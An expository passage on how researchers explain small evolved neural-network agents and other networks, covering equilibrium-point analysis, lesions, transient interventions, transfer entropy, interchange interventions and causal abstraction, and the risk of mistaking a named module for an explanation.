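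Beer's equilibrium points belong to the agent whose behaviour he was explaining, while those in this work belong to a network that imitates an animal. The animal may produce the same choices in another way, so the fitted dynamics remain a hypothesis about it. Mattar's description of the method in UC San Diego's article *How do we reach decisions* is therefore too strong. He compares it to a detective "uncovering how decisions are actually made by animals and humans".

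Ji-An and colleagues checked the method on simulated learners whose rules they knew. The best fitted networks predicted the choices as well as the true models and had the same number of variables. This is good evidence that the method recovers how choices depend on past events, but weaker evidence about internal parts, since if System A's leaks match, a one-variable network fitted to it would look like System B. The number of units in the best network measures how many summaries of the past are needed to predict the behaviour, but an animal's brain may keep more.

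The method also has practical limits. Ji-An and colleagues needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal before their networks outperformed the established models, although training on a larger network's predictions reduced this to 350 in one task. The type of unit they used restricts the dynamics that a very small network can have.

Researchers could draw firmer conclusions about an artificial agent because they could read its preferences directly from its output. Others had earlier concluded, partly from how often such agents repeated a choice, that the agents plan with a learned model of where each action leads. But this agent's preferences changed more like those of a Bayesian learner, with small deviations that depended on its past inputs. The earlier behavioural measure was compatible with both strategies.

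Another way to test inferred dynamics is to compare them with the real ones. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring neural dynamics, does this with a network trained on a memory task. It compares the equilibrium points only by eye, but nobody can make even that comparison for an animal.

### Equilibrium points in large networks

Beer could calculate the equilibrium points of a network with fourteen neurons for every position of an object. For larger networks, most researchers use a method from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. If F(x) is the rate at which the network's state x changes, they define

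q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

and use a standard optimisation program to find states where q is as small as possible. At an equilibrium point, q is exactly zero. For the single neuron with a self-connection of 8 and a bias of −4, q is about 0.55 at s = 2 and zero at 0.17, 4 and 7.83.

The search finds unstable equilibrium points as well as stable ones. Simulating a network forwards finds only the stable points, and simulating it backwards finds only those that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract activity from some directions and repel it in others. Saddles often lie between two stable states and determine which of them the activity reaches.

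The search can also find slow points, which a list of exact equilibrium points would leave out. At a slow point, the state changes very slowly but doesn't stop. For example, if the bias of the same neuron is −5.1, just outside the range that gives it two stable states, the upper equilibrium point no longer exists. But at s = 6.86, the state falls by only about 0.03 per time constant. A neuron that starts at 7.83 takes about 23 time constants to fall to 6, so it still has a memory for a while.

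Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units trained on the three-pulse memory task that Maheswaranathan and colleagues later used. Starting from 600 states that the network had visited, they found 26 equilibrium points. Eight were stable and held the memories, sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the saddles mattered, they gradually increased the size of a pulse. The activity passed closer to a saddle each time, until the pulse was large enough to send the activity to a different memory.

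They displayed these points using principal components, the directions in which the network's activity varies most. Three components were enough to separate the eight memories, but the effect of the pulses lay mostly in other directions and needed a separate plot. A projection that shows where activity settles can therefore hide what moves it there. Two trajectories can also appear to meet in a projection while being far apart in the variables it leaves out, so Beer checked other projections before concluding that his two bundles merged. When he compared four trials, he plotted the second principal component rather than the first because the trajectories overlapped less. That is a sensible reason for choosing a plot, but it doesn't mean the second component matters more to the agent.

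Equilibrium points also depend on the input that the researcher holds constant. When Sussillo and Barak analysed a network trained on the sine-wave task with 51 frequencies, each equilibrium point existed only for the input that specified its frequency. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a search with the input and noise set to zero, while *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) describes one with the input held at the value that specifies the task. Both approaches are acceptable, but a search without input could miss a state that exists only while a stimulus is present.

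This dependence on equilibrium points has affected which behaviours researchers study. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) reports that they have used the method mostly on cognitive tasks, and much less on the control of movement. To simplify the dynamics around the points, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) looks for low-dimensional surfaces that attract the network's activity and models the motion on them.

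*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) reports a lag like the one in Beer's agent in a much larger network, an image classifier with 4,096 neurons. The classifier receives an image once and then updates its activity over 50 steps, using a memory that also changes at each step. When Hannagan froze the memory, repeated updates nearly always led to one stable equilibrium point. In normal operation, the activity was on average 5.9 units from the previous step's equilibrium point and 41.4 from the current one. The cause is simpler than in Beer's agent. One update brings the activity most of the way to the equilibrium point, but by then the memory has changed and the equilibrium point has moved.

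Hannagan's results also show that analysing the network at a single frozen input can be misleading. The wave of activity that travels across the neurons during classification followed the movement of the equilibrium point, which Hannagan could see only by comparing one frozen step with the next. At any one step, the frozen network behaved much like a chain in which activity passes from one group of neurons to the next, but this chain did not explain the wave. If it had, neurons later in the chain should have peaked later, yet the correlation between a neuron's place in the chain and the time of its peak was only −0.08. The chain changes at every step, so no single version of it could organise activity over all fifty steps.

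## Testing a proposed module by intervening on the network

Calculating where a network's activity is heading can suggest which part produces a behaviour, and Beer used this approach to explain why his agent stops under a circle. To test whether that part does produce the behaviour, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect. The researcher can delete a neuron, briefly cut a connection, raise or lower a neuron's state, or replace a value with one from another run. Each intervention supports a different conclusion, and all are easy to overinterpret.

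### Removing a neuron

A lesion removes or silences a unit or connection. Beer suspected from the wiring that interneuron 10, one of the agent's five (numbered 8 to 12), did very little. It needs a lot of excitation to become active, it inhibits itself, and the sensory neurons either inhibit it strongly or excite it very weakly. When he lesioned it, average performance with diamonds fell only from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent, but performance with circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent.

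The agent still catches most circles without interneuron 10, so the rest of the network must be able to tell the shapes apart, and these figures alone don't show that the neuron is a circle detector. Catching is also easier to disrupt than avoiding, because the agent has to stop underneath a circle but can end up far from a diamond in many ways. A small disturbance late in the object's fall would probably reduce the score for circles more than the score for diamonds, whatever the missing part normally did. Beer attributes the lower circle score to a small but crucial effect that the neuron has at one point in the behaviour. Because the network is symmetrical, interneuron 10 excites both motor neurons equally, so it can do little to steer the agent directly to either side.

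In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, treated three video games as its behaviours, and removed its transistors one at a time. Many removals made no difference and many others stopped all three games, but some stopped only one. The transistors in this last group carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which the games happen to use differently. It would therefore be a mistake to infer, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that they are the transistors for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, because the removals showed only which transistors each game needed and not what those transistors did.

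Lesions are more informative when they remove one ability and leave another intact. In *Evolved Sensor Fusion and Dissociation in an Embodied Agent*, Bongard evolved networks that made a simulated four-legged agent walk towards the source of a chemical. The agent had touch sensors in its feet, angle sensors in four joints and a chemical sensor on each of two antennae, all connected to six hidden neurons. When both chemical sensors were silenced, the best agent from one run still walked forwards but no longer turned towards the source. Silencing either the first or the fourth hidden neuron had much the same effect.

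This comes close to identifying a steering module, since the agent could still walk without it. Bongard also tested two of the agent's ancestors. In the best network from generation 15, silencing a hidden neuron never had this effect. By generation 25, silencing the fourth neuron had a weak version of it, and by generation 50 silencing both neurons did. Their role in steering seems to have developed gradually.

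However, Bongard judged the similarity from the agent's paths, and the lesions could not show whether the two neurons did anything else. The reverse test was impossible because silencing the touch sensors stopped the agent from walking properly, so nobody could see whether it would still steer. The role of the angle sensors also varied between runs. Silencing them partly disrupted walking in this agent, but agents from two other runs walked just as far without them, although in a different direction.

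### Parts that cover for each other

A part of the network can contribute to behaviour even if lesioning it has no effect. Suppose an agent performs perfectly as long as at least one of two neurons works, and fails completely if both are removed. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, so a researcher who lesioned only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent needs neither.

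Aharonov and colleagues addressed this problem in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), which they tested on the networks of evolved agents. Their method removes neurons in various combinations and looks for the contributions that best predict performance after each combination:

predicted performance = f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + mₙcₙ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is missing, cᵢ is that neuron's contribution, and f is a curve fitted at the same time as the contributions. In the example above, each neuron has a contribution of ½, and f gives 0 when the sum is 0 and full performance when the sum is ½ or 1. If the agent needed both neurons, the contributions would still be ½ each, but f would give full performance only at 1. The contributions are therefore hard to interpret without the curve.

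The method predicted the effects of multiple lesions much better than the results of single lesions did. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations of lesions, so a researcher could test all 32 for Beer's interneurons but would have to sample them in a larger network.

Even a good measure of a neuron's contribution does not establish its function. For example, a neuron that keeps other neurons within their working range might contribute a great deal to every task without carrying any information about the object.

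Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, removed logic gates from Markov brains one at a time to find which were essential. They evolved the brains for two tasks, detecting motion and locating a sound from the difference in its arrival time at two receptors. Among the brains with perfect scores, the motion detectors had an average of 7.92 gates, of which 5.23 were essential, and the sound locators had 9.14, of which 7.13 were essential. They called the remaining gates redundant, which is accurate if it means that a brain can lose any one of them. Some pairs of redundant gates might be essential together, because one can take over when the other is missing.

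### Cutting a connection for a moment

A permanent lesion affects the agent from the start of the trial. By the time the agent reaches the event of interest, it may be in a different place with a different pattern of activity, so the experimenter can't tell what the missing part would have done at that moment. A brief intervention avoids this problem.

Beer used an intervention to test his explanation of how scanning ends. Interneuron 9 is active while the object crosses the agent's field of view from left to right. In the earlier scans, sensory neurons on the right switch interneuron 9 off once the object has passed the middle. In the last scan before a catch, interneuron 9 switches off sooner. Interneuron 12 becomes active at about this time and strongly inhibits interneuron 9. It also excites the motor neuron that interneuron 9 inhibits and inhibits the one that interneuron 9 excites.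 Beer therefore proposed that interneuron 12 ends the scan both by silencing interneuron 9 and by counteracting its effect on the motors.

This explanation predicts that if the connection from 12 to 9 fails just as the object enters the central region, where the agent would normally come to rest, interneuron 9 will stay active and the agent will move too far. Beer cut the connection then in trials with circles that had started on the agent's right. Interneuron 9 stayed active for about as long as in the earlier scans. The agent moved past the circle and then avoided it, much as it would avoid a diamond but one scan later.

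This is stronger evidence than the removal of interneuron 10, because Beer predicted which connection would matter, when it would matter and how the behaviour would change. It shows that the agent needs the connection in order to stop under these circles. But calling the connection a "catch command" would be wrong, because the same inhibition would have a different effect at another moment. Beer accepts this kind of perturbation as evidence that a part has a role in the dynamics, but not that it represents anything.

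The lag that makes the agent overshoot is even harder to assign to one part, because changing any neuron's time constant impaired the agent's behaviour.

### Correlation and causation inside the network

Recordings were almost no help in finding the neurons that mattered in Fitzpatrick's agent. Fitzpatrick found that every interneuron's activity correlated with the object's width, which is unsurprising given how densely the neurons are connected, so a researcher who recorded from any of them could have reported a width neuron.

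Fitzpatrick then applied kicks (small, sudden changes to a single interneuron's state) at different times during a trial. Kicking three of the five interneurons had little effect on where the agent ended up, regardless of timing. Kicks to the other two, neurons 2 and 5, also had little effect for most of the trial, but between about 50 and 100 time steps, a kick to either could make the agent respond as if the object had the opposite shape. Changing the object's shape had altered the agent's response during roughly the same period.

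That result applied to objects that started on the agent's right. For objects on the left, the sensitive neurons were 1 and 4, as the symmetry of the network requires. The sensitive period also moved with the object's distance. If neurons 2 and 5 formed a width module, it would work only briefly and only for objects on one side.

The kicks identified where and when small changes could alter the outcome, but not what the neurons' normal activity contributed. In the sensitive period, the agent is close to a boundary between states that lead to opposite outcomes. A kick to neuron 2 can push the agent across this boundary even if neuron 2 did not carry information about the width. A neuron might also matter even if kicking it did not change the outcome, because a larger kick, or one in the other direction, could have had an effect.

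Correlation is a crude measure, and neuroscientists often use transfer entropy to look for causal influence in recordings instead. It measures how much knowing the present state of X reduces uncertainty about the next state of Y, once the present state of Y is known:

TE(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ)

H is uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". This version uses only the latest state of each unit, which suits a Markov brain because its next state depends only on its current one.

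Transfer entropy fails completely for an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If both inputs are random, knowing one of them gives no information about the output, so the transfer entropy from each input is zero. Yet the two inputs together determine the output, and flipping either one always flips it. The error is smaller for an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its output has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for.

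Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested transfer entropy on their evolved brains, whose wiring they knew. They recorded every unit during every possible trial and counted any transfer entropy above zero as a sign of influence. This detected 69.8 per cent of the real influences in the motion brains and 80.9 per cent in the sound brains. But most pairs of units in these brains do not influence each other, so even a low rate of false alarms meant that more than half of the detected connections did not exist. On average, the measure found 13.1 real influences and 15.2 false ones in a motion brain, and 21.5 real and 34.4 false ones in a sound brain. Some of the false connections went from an effect to its cause, which can happen when a repeating signal creates accidental correlations.

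Recordings from animals are noisier and cover only some neurons, so transfer entropy could easily do worse there. The list of real influences was itself an approximation, worked out from the wiring and the gates' logic. Requiring a higher transfer entropy would remove some false alarms, but also some correct detections.

A full wiring diagram is not enough to determine what caused a particular action. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) analysed Markov brains of up to eight units that caught or avoided falling blocks. For each action, they used the brain's complete transition table to find which earlier states of its units had made a difference. One agent moved right at two different times. One of its sensors connected directly to both motor units but helped cause only the later movement. A unit could also be a cause by being off.

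Averaged over many actions, the analysis showed that hidden units accounted for a larger share of the causes in agents with one sensor, which had to rely more on memory, than in agents with two. The wiring did not reveal this difference, because the density of connections to the motor units was similar in both groups. These results depend on Juel and colleagues' definition of a cause, which they acknowledge is not the only one. Unlike transfer entropy, this definition cannot be checked against an independent answer, even when the whole brain is known.

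### Swapping values between runs

Removing a neuron or perturbing its activity may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. An interchange intervention instead uses a value that the network itself produces. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces an internal value with the one it had in a run on another input, the donor. The rest of the network then runs with the replaced value.

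Fitzpatrick's test with one sensor responding to the opposite shape was close to this, except that he made the change at the input. Inside a system, interchange interventions can separate Systems A and B, which no choice of stimuli could distinguish. Suppose neither system leaks. In the base run, the stimuli are 10 and then 12, and in the donor run they are 4 and then 5. Left alone, both systems answer "second larger" in both runs. The experimenter now waits until both stimuli of the base run have arrived and swaps one value:

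| Value swapped | Base value | Donor value | Resulting difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First store of System A | 10 | 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | second larger |
| Second store of System A | 12 | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 | first larger |
| Comparator output of System A | 2 | 1 | 1 | second larger |
| Variable of System B | 2 | 1 | 1 | second larger |

Swapping the second store makes System A give an answer that it gave in neither of the original runs, because it now compares the donor's second stimulus with the base's first. System B cannot make this comparison, since by then it holds only the difference.

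To test whether System A's comparator is a separate part, the experimenter could use a donor run with stimuli of 9 and 3. Swapping in the comparator's output from that run, −6, changes the answer to "first larger" while the stores still hold 10 and 12. The comparator's output therefore controls the answer, and the experimenter can change that output without changing the stored values.

The time of the swap matters. Before the second stimulus arrives, the variable in System B is −10 in the base run and −4 in the donor run. Swapping it and then presenting the 12 gives 8. Swapping the first store of System A at the same time also gives 8, and the two systems would match for any other stimuli too. An experimenter who tested only this moment would correctly conclude that both systems store the first stimulus, but might miss that System B later overwrites it.

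In an agent that moves, a swap changes where the agent goes and therefore what it senses, so its later behaviour reflects more than the swapped value. The experimenter can limit this by measuring the immediate effect on the motor neurons, or by replaying the base run's sensory input to the network regardless of what the agent does.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a general theory of this kind of test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for explaining neural networks, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to what happens inside them. The researcher writes the proposed explanation as an algorithm with named variables and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable. In the strict version set out in *Parasite Features* (2026), the match holds if swapping values between any two runs changes the network's output exactly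 as the corresponding swap changes the algorithm's output. In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps for which the two outputs agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

By this standard, System B does not implement the algorithm of System A, because nothing in it corresponds to the second store. System A does implement the algorithm of System B if the researcher considers only the moment after both stimuli. At that point the comparator's output in System A behaves like the variable in System B, and the researcher can ignore the stores. A match can therefore be correct at its own level of detail and still leave out parts of the network.

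The strict version requires each variable to have its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is in a network. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers have loosened the requirement. They convert a layer's activity into new coordinates with a reversible mapping, swap values there, and convert the result back.

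The mapping can then do work that the network doesn't do. The earlier change of coordinates replaced System A's two stores, m₁ and m₂, with their difference p and their sum q. Now imagine a machine that physically contains only p and q, and answers from p alone. In the base run, p is 2 and q is 22, and in the donor run they are 1 and 9. A researcher looking for two stores could define them as

m₁ = (q − p)/2

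m₂ = (q + p)/2

This gives 10 and 12 for the base run, and 4 and 5 for the donor. Replacing m₂ with 5 and converting back gives p = −5 and q = 15, so the machine answers "first larger", just as System A did. Their answers match for every pair of runs. But the machine never uses q to produce an answer. The mapping used q to calculate the new p, and that calculation included the subtraction 5 − 10.

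The new state can also arise naturally, from stimuli of 10 and 5. A lesion does reveal the problem, because removing q never changes the machine's answers, while erasing either store in System A changes many of them. The lesion shows which variables the machine uses, and the swaps how their values affect the answer.

That mapping was linear, so each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the old ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each output, every layer has a state that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. A sufficiently complex mapping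 can then identify the two runs' inputs from the layer's activity, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer.

They also trained mappings to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a small network received four items and had to report whether the first pair and the last pair were either both equal or both unequal. The proposed algorithm checked each pair separately and then compared the results. With linear mappings, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the results of the two checks were easiest to find earlier in the network. With more flexible mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were. The most complex mapping reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

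The other main test used language models of four sizes from the Pythia family. In each sentence, one of two named people gave something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. After training, the two smallest models still hadn't learned the task, but the mappings fit them only slightly less well. These results go further than the proof, which assumes that the network performs the task.

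One algorithm, which copied the first item before calculating the answer, did not match, and accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings were too small for it. The proof guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. They describe the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. This only partly defends the method, because they measured accuracy on swaps they had not used in training.

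*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the mapping between them is unconstrained. But it argues that the proof does not settle which mappings to allow, or how the network's states show up in the agent's behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits the mappings to linear ones of bounded size, but notes that a network and an algorithm can still match in more than one way.

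In the largest Pythia model tested, which had 410 million parameters, a complex mapping gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear mappings came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. A match is therefore better evidence for a proposed module when the researcher has limited the mapping in advance and the same kind of mapping fails on an untrained network. But networks sometimes encode information in ways that no linear mapping can find, so a strict limit may hide a real module. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how complex the mapping should be.

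## When a module only re-describes the behaviour

Interventions can show that an agent's behaviour depends on a neuron, but researchers still have to decide what the neuron's function is. They often name the function after the behaviour they set out to explain, and it is easy to mistake that name for an explanation.

### How a description becomes a cause

The mistake has three steps. A researcher shows that an agent performs some function, such as avoiding objects wider than 33 units. The researcher then assumes that some part of the agent performs this function and calls that part a width comparator. Finally, the researcher explains that the agent avoids wide objects because its width comparator detects them.

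If the avoidance is the only evidence for the comparator, then saying that the agent has a comparator only re-describes the avoidance in terms of internal parts. Treating the comparator as a real thing inside the agent is a further step, called reification.

Molière mocked this kind of explanation in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a would-be doctor declares that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. His answer does give some information, because it locates the cause in the opium rather than in, say, the patient's expectations. Similarly, "width comparator" locates the cause in the agent's network. For Beer's agent even that would be misleading, because the behaviour also depends heavily on the geometry of the eye and the agent's own movements.

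The first two steps do no harm if the researcher treats the part as a guess and then tests it. Four tests help separate a real module from a re-description. First, researchers should be able to identify the module without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, for example from its connections or from its response to a stimulus while the agent cannot move. Second, the module should do the same job at different times and in different surroundings. Third, researchers should be able to alter one ability by changing the module, while leaving other abilities intact. Fourth, the claim that the module exists should predict something that the original behaviour did not already show.

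A part can pass some of these tests and fail others. The fruit fly's motion-detecting cells do well, because physiologists can measure each cell's preferred direction directly, and silencing the cells removes the fly's turning response to moving stripes. The two neurons that mattered in Fitzpatrick's agent do badly on the test of whether a part keeps the same role, because they could alter the outcome only briefly and only for objects on one side.

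The demand for new predictions can expose a re-description before anyone looks inside. People judge an object's size more accurately by sight and touch together than by either alone. Statistically optimal integration explains this as an average weighted by reliability. If the separate estimates have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate has a variance of

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

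With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, the combined standard deviation is about 0.71. The most successful network that Rohde evolved to compare sizes was also more accurate with two inputs than with one, but its accuracy improved far more than the formula allows, so the improvement does not show that the network contained a part for combining them. A part that averages should also give an answer between the two inputs when they disagree, but most of the eight networks Rohde examined gave answers far outside that range.

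Much of the apparent benefit of a second sense came from how Rohde set up the one-sense trials. The unused input carried strong noise, and the networks had evolved solutions that incorporated it. When Rohde removed the noise, five of the eight networks could no longer compare sizes with one sense. The other three became more accurate with one sense than with two.

### A neuron that seemed to measure success

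A neuron's activity can closely follow a useful quantity even if the neuron's function is not to measure it. Rohde and Di Paolo showed this for value systems in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*. A value system, in the sense they criticise, is a part of the brain that evaluates how well things are going and uses the result to direct learning.

The idea comes from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. In his theory, a value system for reaching becomes active when the hand comes close to its target, and its signal strengthens the connections that took part in the movement. Evolution sets the system's standards in advance. Cells in the brain stem and limbic system give the theory some support, because their activity accompanies important events and affects how connections in the cortex change. Rohde and Di Paolo ask what one can infer from such a correspondence.

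They evolved a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors, one facing 60 degrees to the left and the other 60 to the right. Each sensor gave only an on-or-off reading, so the robot had no direct measure of its distance from a light. In each trial, four to six lights appeared one after another in different places. The controller was a CTRNN with up to five hidden neurons and an extra output neuron, the estimator, which received signals but sent none. The fitness function multiplied a score for approaching the lights by a score for how closely the estimator's output followed the robot's progress towards them.

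Rohde and Di Paolo analysed one simple agent that used the most common strategy and had no hidden neurons or feedback connections. Its estimator neuron still followed the robot's progress very closely. Someone who had recorded only this neuron and the distance to the light would have had good reason to call the neuron a value system.

The neuron actually responded to which sensors were on, not to distance. Its output was about 0 when the left sensor was off, about 0.5 when both sensors were on, and about 0.8 when only the left one was on. This rule worked because of how the robot moved. The robot turned right until the light reached its left sensor, approached with the light passing in and out of the right sensor's range, and then circled the light anticlockwise, keeping it on the left. The robot was therefore usually still approaching when both sensors were on, and had usually arrived once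 only the left one had been on for long. The stretches with both sensors on became shorter as the robot got closer, so the neuron's average output rose gradually even though its output had only three levels.

If the neuron measured success, using it to guide learning should keep the robot successful. To test this, Rohde and Di Paolo ran a second round of evolution that used the neuron's output in place of the fitness score and could change only the three connections from the sensors to the motors. Small changes to these connections ruined the robot's light-seeking, and after 50 generations it avoided the light. The neuron had rewarded any movement that kept the light on the left sensor and off the right one. Rohde and Di Paolo call it "semantic drift" when the neuron's rule stays the same but its output no longer indicates success.

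In other runs, they allowed the estimator neuron to send signals to the rest of the network, and some of the resulting robots depended on it to find lights. In these robots, the neuron only inverted the signal from the right sensor and passed it on. When the light left that sensor's range, the neuron inhibited the right motor and helped to turn the robot left. Yet a lesion would have stopped the robot from finding lights, and the neuron's activity closely matched the robot's progress. Together, these results would have looked like strong evidence for a value system.

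The estimator is therefore a real part, but its name is wrong. It responds to light on the left but not on the right however the robot moves, and a researcher could confirm this without watching the robot seek lights. It measures success only while the robot keeps to one way of moving.

Rohde and Di Paolo accept that structures like value systems exist in animals and matter for learning. But their claim that an embodied value system is a contradiction in terms goes beyond their evidence. Evolution had selected the estimator to track the success of a robot that already behaved in a certain way, not to guide learning. A signal selected to guide learning might be much harder to distort.

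Another experiment suggests that such estimates are fragile. Rohde and Di Paolo started with agents already good at finding lights and evolved an estimator for them. On average, both the estimates and the light-seeking were better when they froze the connections controlling movement than when they let those connections evolve too.

### Recognising a partner

An ability can seem to belong to an individual even though much of it depends on someone else. Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart designed the perceptual crossing experiment to study this. Two blindfolded people each move a cursor along a line whose ends join. Each person feels a touch on one finger whenever their cursor meets the other person's cursor, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that copies the other person's movements at a fixed distance. All three feel the same. When the two cursors meet, both people feel it, but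 nobody feels a touch on their own shadow. Their task is to click when they meet the other person's cursor.

People succeed at this because they meet each other more often than they meet the shadow. A touch from the shadow was about as likely to produce a click as a touch from the partner. For example, someone who touches the partner 300 times and the shadow 100 times, and clicks after one touch in ten, will click 30 times on the partner and 10 times on the shadow without being able to tell them apart. A psychologist might propose that each person has a module for detecting whether something responds to them, but this success doesn't require one.

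The difference in encounters arises because both people are searching. When their cursors meet, both turn back and meet again. When one of them finds the other's shadow, the other feels nothing and keeps moving, which takes the shadow away.

Simulated agents can do a version of the task in which they only have to find each other and stay close. Experimenters evolved a pair with identical networks of three neurons. In a typical trial, each agent moved back and forth across its stationary object, left it after the third contact, and later stayed with its partner. The third contact lasted 116 time steps with the object and 56 with the partner. When the experimenters shrank the object, the third contact with it shortened to 101 steps and the agents never left. When they enlarged the agents, the third contact between partners lengthened to 108 steps and the agents drifted apart.

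These tests suggested that the network contained a timer and a comparator with a limit of about 105 steps. But in another trial the agents separated after a contact of only 64 steps, when that mechanism should have kept them together. The experimenters found no timer or comparator in the network. The effect of a new contact depended on its length and on the network's state, which earlier contacts had changed. The partner also affected the contact's length, because it was moving in the opposite direction.

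The experimenters also swapped the two agents' sensory signals, and the average score stayed at 0.87 out of 1. This is limited evidence that individual perception hardly matters, because the swap makes no difference while the agents are touching each other, when both receive the same signal.

A high score can also hide a different kind of dependence on the surroundings. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo report in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents* that many successful agents in their earlier work relied on the stationary object or the shadow. For example, meeting the shadow first might prepare an agent to respond correctly when it met the partner next, so "partner detector" would be a poor name for anything inside such an agent.

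Merritt and colleagues therefore evolved agents in three versions of the task: the usual one, one without the stationary object and one without the shadow. They ran 100 searches for each of three network sizes, from two to four neurons, and tested the best controller from each search on 36,000 combinations of starting positions. Of the 300 controllers, 26 scored above 0.99. These 26 also worked when Merritt and colleagues moved the stationary objects or changed the distance of the shadows.

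There is more reason to credit the 26 with an ability of their own than to credit agents that needed the shadow, because the 26 keep the ability when their surroundings change. But they don't all use it the same way. In seven, the two agents kept crossing each other, while in most of the others they crossed a few times and then stayed close together.

In a related task, we can calculate what the interaction contributes. Froese, Lenay and Ikegami (2012), in *Imitation by social interaction?*, modelled a puzzle about newborns, who have been reported to imitate facial expressions although they have never seen their own faces. In the model, each agent has a sensor and a body joined by a rigid link. The body lies at a distance D₁ to the right of the sensor in one agent and D₂ in the other; negative values mean it lies to the left. An agent can feel the other's body with its sensor but cannot sense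 either distance. The two bodies match when D₁ = −D₂.

Suppose that the agents take turns placing their sensors on each other's bodies. If the second agent's sensor is at x₂, its body is at x₂ + D₂, and the first agent moves its sensor there. The first agent's body is then at x₂ + D₂ + D₁, so the second agent moves its sensor to that point. In each round, the pair shifts by

D₁ + D₂

If D₁ = 10 and D₂ = −7, the pair drifts three units to the right every round and stops only when the bodies match. The drift therefore measures the mismatch, although neither agent has the information to calculate it.

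Lenay and Stewart found that people could match their bodies in this way, and Froese and colleagues found that simulated agents could too. Froese and colleagues discuss the objection that the interaction might only provide input for mechanisms inside each individual. They reply that in their model the network, the agent's behaviour and the interaction cannot be cleanly separated. But the objection still has some force, at least for the human experiment, because the participants needed a rule for responding to the drift. They got it from their instructions, which specified the button to press for each direction. The interaction removes the need for a part that compares the two bodies, but each individual still needs some way to respond to the result.

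### What counts as a representation

Researchers disagree about whether simple agents contain representations, meaning internal states that stand for something outside the agent. As with modules, an observer can easily name an internal state after something in the environment and then treat the name as evidence that the state represents it.

For Beer, a representation must literally re-present something, and it must play this role in the agent's own workings. He found no circle or corner detectors in his agent, no combination of interneuron activity that served to re-present width, and no straightforward neural correlate of its decision. The same interneurons were active under both circles and diamonds, and several times in one trial. For example, under a circle that starts on the agent's right, the interneurons become active in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12.

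These four interneurons have roles that concern position and movement, and none of the roles matches a category such as "circle". Each interneuron inhibits the motor neuron on its own side and excites the one on the other side. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 to objects on the opposite side.

Beer also argues against weaker definitions of representation. Any agent with an internal state can respond differently to the same stimulus depending on its past. If having such a state were enough, physical systems in general would have representations, and the claim that minds work by representing would lose its empirical content. He also does not think that the agent misrepresents a circle when it wrongly avoids one. He compares the error to a mistimed throw in juggling, after which the juggler and the balls are no longer coordinated.

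Beer's negative finding depends on this strict standard. A statistical decoder could probably recover an object's width from the interneurons of Beer's agent, since every interneuron in Fitzpatrick's agent correlated with width. But Beer claims that no part of his own agent uses this activity as a measurement of width, and his best evidence is that he could explain the agent's behaviour without assuming such a measurement.

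Marstaller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about representation in similar agents by defining it in terms of information. Their measure, R, is the information that an agent's internal state provides about the environment beyond what its sensors provide at that moment:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

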